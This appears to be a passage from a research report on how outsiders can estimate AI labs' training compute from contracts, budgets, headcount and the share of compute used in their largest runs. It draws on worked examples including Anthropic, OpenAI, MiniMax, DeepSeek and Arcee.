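The table collects the conversions. All the results describe what the agreements offer at full size, not what is running.

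| What the companies disclose | Example | H100e at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars over a term | Meta and CoreWeave, $14.2 billion through 2031 | 175,000–220,000 |
| Monthly payment | Reflection and SpaceX, $150 million | 45,000–60,000 at SpaceX's 2026 prices; 130,000 at 2025 prices |
| Monthly payment and chips | Anthropic and SpaceX, $1.25 billion for 325,000 chips | about 515,000 |
| Chips | Anthropic and Google, up to 1 million TPUs | up to 2.3 million |
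| Power | Thinking Machines and Nvidia, at least 1 gigawatt | 1.2–2.1 million if the gigawatt covers only computing equipment |

### How long chips take to arrive

A lab can't train on chips until they are installed, and Epoch assumes that they start running one and a half to six months after Nvidia records their sale. Chip purchases are growing so fast that this delay leaves a large part of a company's fleet idle at any time. Epoch estimates that only about 69% of the AI computing power Google owned and 74% of what Meta owned was running at the end of 2025.

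The wait after an announcement is usually longer, because the supplier may still have to build the data centre and buy the chips. Thinking Machines and Nvidia were aiming to start deployment in early 2027, nearly a year after they announced their partnership, and Nvidia's announcement doesn't give a date for the full gigawatt. Patel and colleagues report that Google has struggled to deploy TPUs as fast as it wants because it lacks power. Slow contracting is part of the problem, since Google can take up to three years to sign a master agreement with a new data-centre company.

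Customers can get access to chips that are already running much faster. Reflection announced its agreement on 22 June 2026 and was due to pay the full fee from 1 July. Google signed with SpaceX on 5 June and pays a smaller fee while the capacity grows, then the full fee from October.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave shows how far a lab's compute can lag behind an announced deal. CoreWeave's chief executive said the capacity would come online "in 2026". CoreWeave reported about $2 billion in revenue for the first quarter of that year. One customer accounted for 45% of it, another for 20%, and no other for more than 10%. Epoch is almost certain that the two large customers were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate.

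At 2025 prices, $800 million a year buys 60,000 to 75,000 H100e, so counting the whole contract would have overstated Meta's CoreWeave capacity by a factor of about three. The figure is an average over three months when capacity was probably growing, so Meta may have been using more by the end of March.

This method works only when the supplier publishes accounts and is small enough for one customer to stand out. CoreWeave meets both conditions, but Google's revenue is so large that a neolab's chip rental would not stand out in its accounts.

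Epoch is similarly cautious about the rest of Meta's cloud contracts. The 2025 contracts it lists would total $7–8 billion a year at full size, if the Oracle deal lasts six years. Epoch gives a 25% chance that none of this capacity was running at the end of 2025. Its median estimate for Meta's actual spending rate is about $1.1 billion a year, roughly a seventh of the full amount.

### "Up to", "at least" and letters of intent

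Anthropic's agreement with Google covers *up to* one million TPUs, so an outsider can use a million as a ceiling but not as a best guess. The words "at least" before a figure set a minimum only if the parties have signed a contract that obliges them to deliver that amount.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced their largest plan as a letter of intent, which usually records what the parties plan to do without binding them to do it. According to Nvidia (2025), OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt was deployed. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's press release lists both the investment and the timetable among the things that might turn out differently.

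Press reports in February 2026 said that Nvidia would instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round, less than a third of the maximum in the letter.

The ten gigawatts in the letter of intent was more than five times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI says it was using at the end of 2025. Counting the letter as capacity would have greatly overstated what the company could train in the following year. A letter of intent is better read as evidence of ambition, and should add nothing to an estimate of current capacity until a contract or a working data centre confirms it.

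### Exit clauses

A signed contract may commit the customer to far less than its headline value. Either side can end Reflection's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection has in effect promised to pay for about six months, or $900 million of the $6.3 billion.

SpaceX's larger agreements are similar. Google can end its agreement by giving 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX hasn't provided all the chips by 30 September, then after another month Google can leave immediately or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, according to the filing that Virginia Business quotes. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the Anthropic and Google agreements, with a headline value of about $75 billion, could oblige the customers to pay at most about $9 billion.

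That calculation assumes Anthropic could give notice as soon as it signed, as the original S-1 allowed. In the revised version that robonomics quotes, Anthropic must wait three months first, which raises the firm amount for the two agreements to about $13 billion. Reflection's six months bring it to $13.9 billion.

SpaceX's own accounts show a similar figure. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026) reports $14.1 billion in new cloud agreements, while the headline values of the three deals total more than $80 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that SpaceX counts only payments that customers can't cancel.

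An exit clause limits how far ahead an outsider can count on a lab's capacity, but it doesn't reduce the capacity the lab has today. Reflection can use its chips fully until somebody gives notice, and the 90-day notice period is nearly long enough for a 100-day training run. SpaceX can give notice too, and it has its own use for the chips, since it trains its Grok models in the same data centres.

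### Chips that serve customers

Labs with popular products need many of their chips to answer users' requests. Google described its SpaceX agreement as bridge capacity to meet growing demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic will use its chips from SpaceX mainly to run Claude for subscribers. Adding all 515,000 H100e to an estimate of Anthropic's training capacity would therefore overstate it.

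A ceiling on training compute should include chips meant for customers, though a best guess should not assign all of them to training. If Anthropic moves its subscribers' requests to SpaceX's chips, it can train on chips elsewhere that would otherwise have served those subscribers. SpaceX did something similar when it rented out the older Colossus 1 site and moved its own training to Colossus 2.

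The problem is smaller for a neolab with no product, since it has few users to serve, but it will grow if the lab launches a product. Thinking Machines and Nvidia say their gigawatt will support both training frontier models and "platforms delivering customizable AI at scale", but they don't say how much will go to each.

### What the lab can pay for

Nvidia's announcement with Thinking Machines doesn't give a price for the gigawatt, but 2025 rental rates allow a rough estimate. A gigawatt would power about 478,000 GB200s. Renting them at $3.30 an hour each would cost $13.8 billion a year. Anthropic pays SpaceX more, about $25 billion a year per gigawatt by robonomics' estimate.

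Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion by The Economist's count, which would pay for less than eight weeks of a gigawatt at the lower price. Nvidia has also made what it calls a "significant investment" in the lab, of undisclosed size. To run the gigawatt for a year, Thinking Machines would need nearly $12 billion more from Nvidia, other investors, lenders or customers.

If Thinking Machines spent its $2 billion over a year, it could pay for about 145 megawatts. That is 175,000 H100e with GB200s, or about 310,000 with Vera Rubin if those chips are as efficient as the higher estimate above and cost the same per megawatt. Either amount would make the company a large user of computing, but both are far below the 1.2 million H100e or more in the announcement.

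The contract probably limits Reflection more tightly than its finances do, at least at first. Reflection committed to six months of payments, and Nvidia's $800 million investment alone covers more than five. During those six months, the contract sets how many SpaceX chips Reflection can use. Keeping the chips through 2029 would cost $1.8 billion a year, so whether Reflection can do that depends on its finances.

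A lab's capacity at a given date should therefore be estimated as the smaller of what its agreements offer by then and what it can pay for. The Nvidia partnership gives Thinking Machines no capacity before early 2027, however much money the lab has. After that, money is the tighter limit unless the lab raises far more.

The rule gives a ceiling only if the outsider knows about all of a lab's agreements. Labs don't have to announce them, and a private lab may rent chips from a supplier that nobody has reported. If there could be other agreements, only the lab's money sets a ceiling, and the known contracts are just evidence of its probable capacity.

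The rule also requires an up-to-date budget. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing. The rented TPUs alone would cost $8.4 billion a year, so an outsider relying on the 2025 figure might have doubted that Anthropic could pay for them. By May 2026 it had agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year, more than twice its reported cloud spending for all of 2025. A new funding round can raise a neolab's budget just as suddenly, even if the lab has no revenue.

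## What headcount adds

A lab pays for its staff and its chips from the same money, so an outsider who knows its headcount can subtract staff pay from its budget to find the most it could spend on compute. This method is sound, but it barely changes the estimate for a well-funded lab. Headcount is a much weaker basis for ruling out frontier-scale training at a lab with few employees, since that requires assuming that a run close in size to the largest known ones takes hundreds of people.

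### Subtracting payroll

The subtraction requires cash pay per employee, which private labs rarely publish. The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter and had about 5,300 employees. About $1.1 billion of the personnel spending was stock. The other $611 million, annualized, is about $460,000 per employee. The true average was probably a little higher, because Anthropic was hiring quickly and had fewer employees earlier in the quarter.

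*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes base salaries of $140,000 to $160,000 plus 25–40% for taxes and benefits, which gives a lower figure of about $200,000 per employee per year. A generous upper figure is $1 million. Anthropic's chief financial officer earned a salary of $706,250 in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

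The table applies these figures to a lab with 50 employees.

| Cash cost per employee | Yearly payroll | Share of $2 billion | Share of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $10 million | 0.5% | 20% |
| $460,000 | $23 million | 1.2% | 46% |
| $1 million | $50 million | 2.5% | 100% |

$2 billion buys 1.43e27 FLOP at $2 per H100e-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Subtracting a $23 million payroll from the budget lowers that to 1.41e27. A 30% error in the price of a chip-hour would change the estimate as much as subtracting a year's pay for 1,300 people.

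For a lab with $50 million, the same payroll lowers the total from 3.6e25 to 1.9e25 FLOP, and a second year of payroll would leave $4 million for everything else.

An estimate of the most a lab could have spent on chips should use the lowest plausible pay and count only the years people have actually worked. A lab that grew steadily from nobody to 50 people over two years has paid for about 50 person-years, half of what multiplying its current headcount by two years would give.

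### Keeping equity out of the budget

Shares make up much of the pay at AI labs, but granting them uses none of the lab's cash. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts Anthropic's average cost per employee at $106,920 a month, including stock. Using that figure to estimate cash pay would overstate it almost threefold.

Using the market value of employees' shares would be far worse. At $83 a share, the stock options and awards that Anthropic's employees hold cover shares worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. Fifty people at that average would hold $2.2 billion, so subtracting their holdings from a $2 billion budget would leave nothing for chips.

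A lab does spend cash on equity when it buys shares back from its staff. Anthropic did so in June 2025, and its chief executive received $1.15 million from the buyback, according to Financial Express.

### How staff costs compare with compute

If labs spent a stable fraction of their money on staff, an outsider could estimate their compute from their payroll. Cottier and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to measure that fraction, for four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra.

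"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates staff costs from the list of contributors that each developer published. For every model except Gemini Ultra, it assumes that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on the project, with a median of 20%. It multiplies this by pay and by the length of the project, from the first experiments to publication. Total pay, including equity, has a median of $330,000 a year and a 90% interval of $210,000 to $690,000. For computing, the paper counts experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run, and spreads the purchase cost of the chips over their useful life.

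Research and development staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing each model. Without equity, the range falls to about 20% to 33%. (The paper's introduction gives the lower end as 19%, and its results section gives 21%.) Cottier and colleagues think the 49% figure, for Gemini Ultra, is unusually high. Google gets its own chips cheaply, and Gemini's list of 941 contributors may have inflated the estimate of staff time.

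These shares are too high for a neolab that rents its chips. In the same study, training costs based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those based on spreading out the purchase cost. Doubling the computing cost lowers the share of cash spent on staff to roughly 10–20%.

Newer figures come from the detailed accounts that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of that year. Staff costs, including equity, therefore made up 25% and 28% of the two items combined, slightly below the range for the older models. Epoch's figure of $2.9 billion for Anthropic's staff in 2025 includes other costs, so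 it can't be compared with these.

Anthropic's filing allows a better comparison for 2026. The company spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of the first half's computing went to training, research and internal use. If that share held in the third quarter, research computing cost about $6.5 billion. Personnel would then account for 21% of combined personnel and research computing costs if stock compensation is included, and under 9% if only cash pay is counted. Both percentages overstate the share for research staff because they include salespeople and administrators.

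The cash share therefore seems to have fallen since 2023, at least at the largest labs, because spending on chips has grown faster than payroll. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending for all of 2023 at $433 million, less than it now spends in a typical week of the third quarter.

### Small teams that trained large models

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with 30 employees, is a recent example of what a small team can do. It released its first dense language model, with 4.5 billion parameters, in July 2025. Its chief technology officer told Interconnects (2026) that a "six-month sprint" then led to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters.

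Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), it uses 13 billion per token and trained on 17 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards training compute:

- 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = about 1.3e24 FLOP

VentureBeat reports that Arcee used 2,048 B300s for 33 days. At 2.5 H100e per chip, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips would have delivered 5.8e24 FLOP, more than four times the count from parameters and tokens. That count is more reliable, and it implies a utilisation of only about 9%. Mixture-of-experts models can be hard to run efficiently, and the chips may not have been training for all 33 days.

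Reports also differ on what the project's $20 million paid for. VentureBeat says Arcee committed it to the single 33-day run, while *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*, a reposted news article, says it covered all the Trinity models over six months. The second account fits rental prices better. The run took 1.6 million chip-hours, so $20 million would mean over $12 per chip-hour, but B300s rented for about $4.55 an hour in late 2025. At that price, the run would have cost about $7 million.

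Arcee had raised just under $50 million, which at $2 per H100e-hour would buy about 27 times the compute Trinity Large used. Subtracting a year's pay for 30 people at $460,000 each only lowers that multiple to about 20. So payroll explained little of the gap between the money raised and the largest run, even at a lab small enough for payroll to matter.

Thirty people can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but Trinity Large was far below frontier scale. Grok 4, the largest known run, used nearly 400 times as much compute. Repeating Grok 4's run in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation would take about 146,000 H100e, compared with Arcee's 5,100. Running that many chips together is a harder engineering problem, and we can't infer from Arcee's experience how many people it takes.

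Arcee also had outside help. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the description published with a later version of the model, lists Prime Intellect as Arcee's computing partner and Datology as its data partner. Both companies appear with Arcee at the top of the technical report. A headcount of 30 therefore leaves out some of the people who made the run possible. A neolab renting from a large cloud provider could get similar help.

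GPT-4 is an older example of a frontier model. According to The Information, OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it published the model. Cottier and colleagues found that GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced training run up to that point. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, and the study assumes that each put in between 5% and 80% of full-time hours, with a median of 20%. The median gives the equivalent of about 57 full-time people, and the range gives 14 to 227.

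Total headcount at a large developer is a poor guide to the size of its training team, because many employees do other work. In Epoch AI's analysis of job postings, sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, though openings don't show the make-up of existing staff. A neolab with no product needs few people in these roles.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, may be reducing the number of engineers a large training run needs. Anthropic says its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, and Anthropic sells coding agents. Still, a training run today probably needs fewer people than a similar one did in 2023.

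### Compute per employee

Dividing a lab's computing capacity by its headcount shows how much computing power per employee different teams have managed. The figures for large developers combine Epoch's capacity estimates, including those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with headcounts from The Information and from The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

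| Lab and date | H100e | Employees | H100e per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 | 770 | about 130 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 209,000 | about 940 | about 220 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | about 2,500 (interpolated) | about 470 |
| Arcee, during the Trinity Large run | 5,100 | 30 | about 170 |

The estimate of 2,500 employees at the end of 2025 is based on the assumption that Anthropic's staff grew at a steady rate from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. If nearly all the hiring came in 2026, the ratio at the end of 2025 could have been as high as 1,270. If nearly all of it came in 2025, the ratio could have been as low as 225.

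Arcee had more computing power per person during its training run than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, although OpenAI's total was 20 times larger. A high ratio of computing power to staff therefore doesn't indicate frontier-scale training. The SpaceX contract gives Reflection AI an estimated 45,000 to 60,000 H100e. At Anthropic's ratio of 470 H100e per employee, a lab with that much computing power would have about 100 to 130 employees.

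These comparisons are rough. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that companies differ in which work they outsource, so two companies with the same headcount can rely on different amounts of labour. The large developers' capacity also includes chips used to serve customers, while Arcee's figure covers a cluster it used for about a month.

### A small staff with a large budget

Payroll gives an outsider a minimum for a lab's spending on things other than chips, which limits how much of its funding could have gone to chips. Headcount sets no other firm bound on training compute. A large staff may work on sales or small experiments, and nobody has established how small a team can manage a frontier-scale run.

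A lab's headcount can still suggest what it would spend on computing if it resembled other labs. For 50 people at $200,000 each, Cottier and colleagues' cash shares, adjusted for rented chips, imply about $40 million to $85 million of computing a year. Anthropic's research computing in late 2026 came to nearly $5 million per employee a year, and at that rate the figure for 50 people would be about $245 million. At $2 per H100e-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, $40 million to $245 million would buy between 3e25 and 1.7e26 FLOP for all the lab's work that year.

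A 50-person lab with $2 billion could rent about 114,000 H100 equivalents for a year, or nearly 2,300 per employee, well above the highest estimate for Anthropic. In 100 days those chips could deliver 3.9e26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's total training compute.

Such a ratio would be unusual but possible. The lab might be keeping most of its money in the bank while its researchers run small experiments, which need few chips per person. Or it might have hired a few experienced engineers, rented a large cluster and relied on its supplier to keep the machines running. Payroll would be about the same in both cases. A lab such as SSI, with billions of dollars and a small staff, could be doing either.

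## How much of a lab's compute goes into its largest run

Two labs with the same budget, chips and number of staff can train models of very different sizes, because they can differ in run share, the fraction of a lab's compute that goes into its largest run. In the earlier example, $1 billion bought 7e26 FLOP, which a lab could use to train one model or to do a thousand runs of 7e23 FLOP each. The run shares that outsiders can calculate range from under 1% to over 60%, a wider spread than for any other factor in the conversion.

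The length of a lab's largest run limits its share of the year's compute, even if the lab does no experiments. If the lab's capacity stays the same all year, a 100-day run on all its chips uses only 27% of the year's compute. A lab that adds chips during the year can exceed that share with a 100-day run at the end of the year, when it has the most chips.

### What counts as part of a run

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training shapes its behaviour, often with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count both stages as the "final training run" of a released model. They exclude experiments, synthetic data (training material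 written by other models) and unreleased models.

Including RL can change the figure a lot. Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1, added between 1% and 30% to the compute used to train the models they were built on. But RL uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. At the medians of those ranges, RL that adds 30% to a model's FLOP adds nearly 70% to its chip-time. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%, which would make the same RL take over twice as much chip-time as pretraining.

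Generating synthetic data adds less, at least in FLOP. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it, so generating all the training data with a model of the same size would add about a third to the run's compute. A larger model would add more, and a lab that discards most of the output could use more compute generating the data than training on it.

Whether to count failed attempts is also a choice. If a developer abandons a run halfway and starts again, counting the abandoned half raises the total by 50%. The lab paid for those operations, but they didn't train the finished model, so they don't belong in its training compute.

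Leaving out unreleased models is a bigger problem when judging secretive labs. If a developer's biggest run of the year failed or stayed internal, Denain and Wu's method counts it among the experiments, and the run share comes out too low. At a lab that releases nothing, the method would find no final runs.

Denain and Wu also measure shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a final run's share of FLOP is higher than its share of spending. The share of spending is the right one for converting money into training compute, since the formula applies the final run's utilisation separately.

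### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024. OpenAI owned few chips that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference (answering users' requests) and $1 billion on research. The research figure was "amortized", or spread over several years in OpenAI's accounts. Epoch assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

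Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch had better evidence about its hardware than about its FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the duration at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives:

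- 63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours = about 185 million chip-hours
- 185 million × $2.12 = about $390 million

GPT-4o cost much less to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates that it took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million to $70 million at $2 per chip-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. All the final runs together came to 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or about $480 million. GPT-4.5 alone accounts for about 8% of R&D compute and 6% of all compute, including inference.

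These percentages are rough because both the cost of GPT-4.5 and the $5 billion for R&D compute are uncertain. Epoch's limits for GPT-4.5 are 10th and 90th percentiles. If errors in cluster size, duration and price are independent, the combined 80% range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million, which is 4% to 15% of R&D compute. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute was $6 billion and the combined share of all final runs falls to 8%. The spending figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast.

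Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, which allows a check that doesn't depend on price. If the fleet grew exponentially at a steady rate, it averaged about 214,000 H100e over 2024, or 1.9 billion chip-hours. GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours would then be about 10% of OpenAI's total compute for the year and, if R&D's share of chips matched its share of spending, 13% of its R&D compute.

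The two answers differ because they imply different prices for compute. Dividing OpenAI's $6.8 billion of compute spending by its estimated chip-hours gives about $3.60 per H100e-hour, far above the $2.12 used for GPT-4.5. Either the training cluster was unusually cheap or one of the estimates is inaccurate. Both methods are consistent with the largest run using somewhere around 10% of R&D compute.

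The share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that went into its largest training run probably fell in 2025, unless an unreleased model used more compute than GPT-5. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from $5 billion to about $9 billion, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch thinks OpenAI was under market pressure and chose not to use the extra time and compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's whole cloud bill for 2025 was $16 billion, about half of which would have gone to R&D. A run that cost less than GPT-4.5's $390 million would be under 5% of R&D compute spending, whether that was $8 billion or $9 billion. An outsider who assumed a constant share would have expected a much larger run than GPT-5's.

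### MiniMax and Z.ai

The accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their Hong Kong listings give firmer spending figures. MiniMax's listing document reports "cloud services expenses related to training" separately from the cost of serving users. These expenses grew from $4.1 million in 2022 to $47.2 million in 2023 and $140.6 million in 2024, then reached $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. They cover model training, experiments with model design, evaluation and early prototypes, but the document doesn't break down the total.

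Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used in each released model's final training run and converted it to dollars at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They compared the result with R&D compute spending from one quarter earlier, since developers pay for training before they release a model. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

Denain and Wu give $141 million as MiniMax's spending from the fourth quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, but that is the total for calendar 2024. According to the listing document, MiniMax spent $103.1 million in the first nine months of 2024, which leaves $37.5 million for the fourth quarter. Adding the $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025 gives $179.9 million.

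Denain and Wu appear to have divided by $180 million rather than $141 million, because that fits their other numbers better. They estimate that Hailuo 02, a video model, cost $18 million to train, about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. If that spending was 22.6% of $180 million, it was $41 million, and Hailuo 02 made up 44% of it. With $141 million, Hailuo 02 would make up 56%. If Denain and Wu did divide by $141 million, the corrected share for all final runs is about 18%.

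Hailuo 02 was probably MiniMax's most expensive training run, so its share of compute spending is the best available estimate of the largest run's share in these accounts. Its estimated cost of $18 million is 10% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending over four quarters. The 90% interval for the cost is $5 million to $51 million, or 3% to 28% of that spending. Including the about $46 million MiniMax spent on inference over the same period lowers the central estimate to 8%.

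The 12.3% for Z.ai has a similar problem. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's R&D compute spending at $216 million for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 combined. But Epoch's breakdown of Z.ai's accounts, cited in the section on headcount, gives $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. That would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024, which is hard to believe. The $216 million may also be a figure for calendar 2024. If so, and if spending was rising during 2024, the true total for the period was at least $290 million. Final runs would then account for 9% or less of spending, unless Denain and Wu calculated the 12.3% from the correct total.

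Z.ai's total also leaves out chips it owns. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Z.ai's legal name, reports capital expenditure of RMB462 million in 2024, or about $64 million, and RMB75 million in 2025. Adding all of the 2024 amount to the $216 million would lower the final-run share from 12.3% to 9.5%. The drop is probably smaller, because servers last for years and some of the money may have been spent on other things.

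Assumptions about utilisation matter more than either correction. Denain and Wu use 15–35% for pretraining because they assume both companies train on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At 40% utilisation, the same FLOP would cost a little over half as much, and MiniMax's share would fall from 22.6% to about 13%. An outsider who combines the 22.6% share with 40% utilisation will overstate the run's compute, because the 22.6% is based on lower utilisation.

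These shares may also have changed. Z.ai's total R&D spending rose 45% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 2.1 billion yuan, 36.6% more than a year earlier, according to The Standard. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much of this spending went to final runs.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the usual example of cheap training. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. This includes post-training, which took only 5,000 of those hours. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on model design, algorithms and data. Many readers still took this figure for the cost of developing the model, or even of running the company.

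In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s. Training V3 used 0.6% of the 438 million chip-hours that all 50,000 would provide if run for a year, or 3% of the 88 million that the H800s alone would provide.

Both percentages depend on an estimate that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed. The 50,000 chips include some that may have arrived after V3's training, and DeepSeek shared its fleet with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. The largest run's true share of 2024 compute could therefore be higher than 3%. Even a run that uses a small share of a year's compute can occupy a sizeable part of a lab's fleet for a short time. V3 trained on 2,048 chips for about 57 days, so it used a fifth of the estimated H800s during that time.

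V3 also shows how much a reported training cost can understate the money behind a model. An outsider who assumed a run share of 100% would have concluded from the $5.6 million figure that DeepSeek was a tiny lab, or from 50,000 chips that V3's training run was over 150 times its actual size.

### Developers that publish their experiments

A few open developers report both the final run and the work that led to it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did so for SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters. Its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives these figures:

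| Work | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 |
| Experiments before the main run | 69,120 |
| Experiments for the later training stage | 46,080 |
| Restarting and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

The main run took 63% of the total, or 74% including the restart and debugging. Even in a well-documented project, counting a failed attempt as part of the run or not changes the result by 11 percentage points.

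The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that develops the open OLMo models, reports a similar share. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison et al., 2025) found that developing a series of its models had about half the environmental impact of training them. If impact is proportional to chip-time, the final runs took about two-thirds of the total. The series includes models of many sizes, so the largest run took a smaller share.

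Arcee's Trinity Large falls between these projects and the commercial labs. At rental prices, its main run cost about 35% of the $20 million reportedly spent on the whole Trinity project. If some of the $20 million went to staff and data, the run's share of compute was higher.

The totals here include less work than those for OpenAI or MiniMax. Hugging Face counted only the experiments for SmolLM3, not its researchers' other projects, while OpenAI's R&D compute includes all of its research that year, much of which may have had nothing to do with GPT-4.5. The open projects are also small, and a team that expects to use a few hundred thousand chip-hours on a model has less reason to run many experiments first. A share of 63% is therefore a reasonable guide for a small lab with one main project, but a poor one for a lab with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on research.

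The table brings the cases together. Its percentages have different denominators, so the second column matters as much as the others.

| Developer and period | Share of what | All final runs | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D compute | 9.6% | about 8% by cost, 13% by chip-time |
| OpenAI, 2025 | R&D compute | no estimate | under 5%, if GPT-5 was the largest |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | R&D compute | 22.6% | about 10% |
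| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | R&D compute bought from suppliers | 12.3%, possibly 9% or less | less than for all final runs |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | a year's use of its estimated chips | no estimate | 0.6–3% |
| Arcee, Trinity models | reported project cost | no estimate | about 35% |
| Ai2, a series of models | project's environmental impact | about 67% | less than for all final runs |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | project's chip-hours | 63% | 63% |

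### Labs with nothing to sell

Most of the commercial figures come from companies with customers. A neolab without a product differs from these companies in some ways that raise the share of compute going into its largest run and in others that lower it.

A neolab without users can put all its compute into research, while labs that serve customers need some for inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and inference took about a fifth of MiniMax's compute spending. A lab without users could therefore have matched OpenAI's R&D compute that year with about half of OpenAI's total capacity. Sutskever has made this argument about SSI. An outsider should apply estimates of the largest run's share of R&D compute to such a neolab's entire compute budget, without subtracting anything for inference.

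The need for experiments probably lowers the largest run's share of compute. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the testing, so their shares should be higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax fits this prediction, though it may also have had direct help, since Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If they are right about followers, a neolab looking for new training methods should have a share closer to OpenAI's than to MiniMax's, because it can't learn from other companies which methods work.

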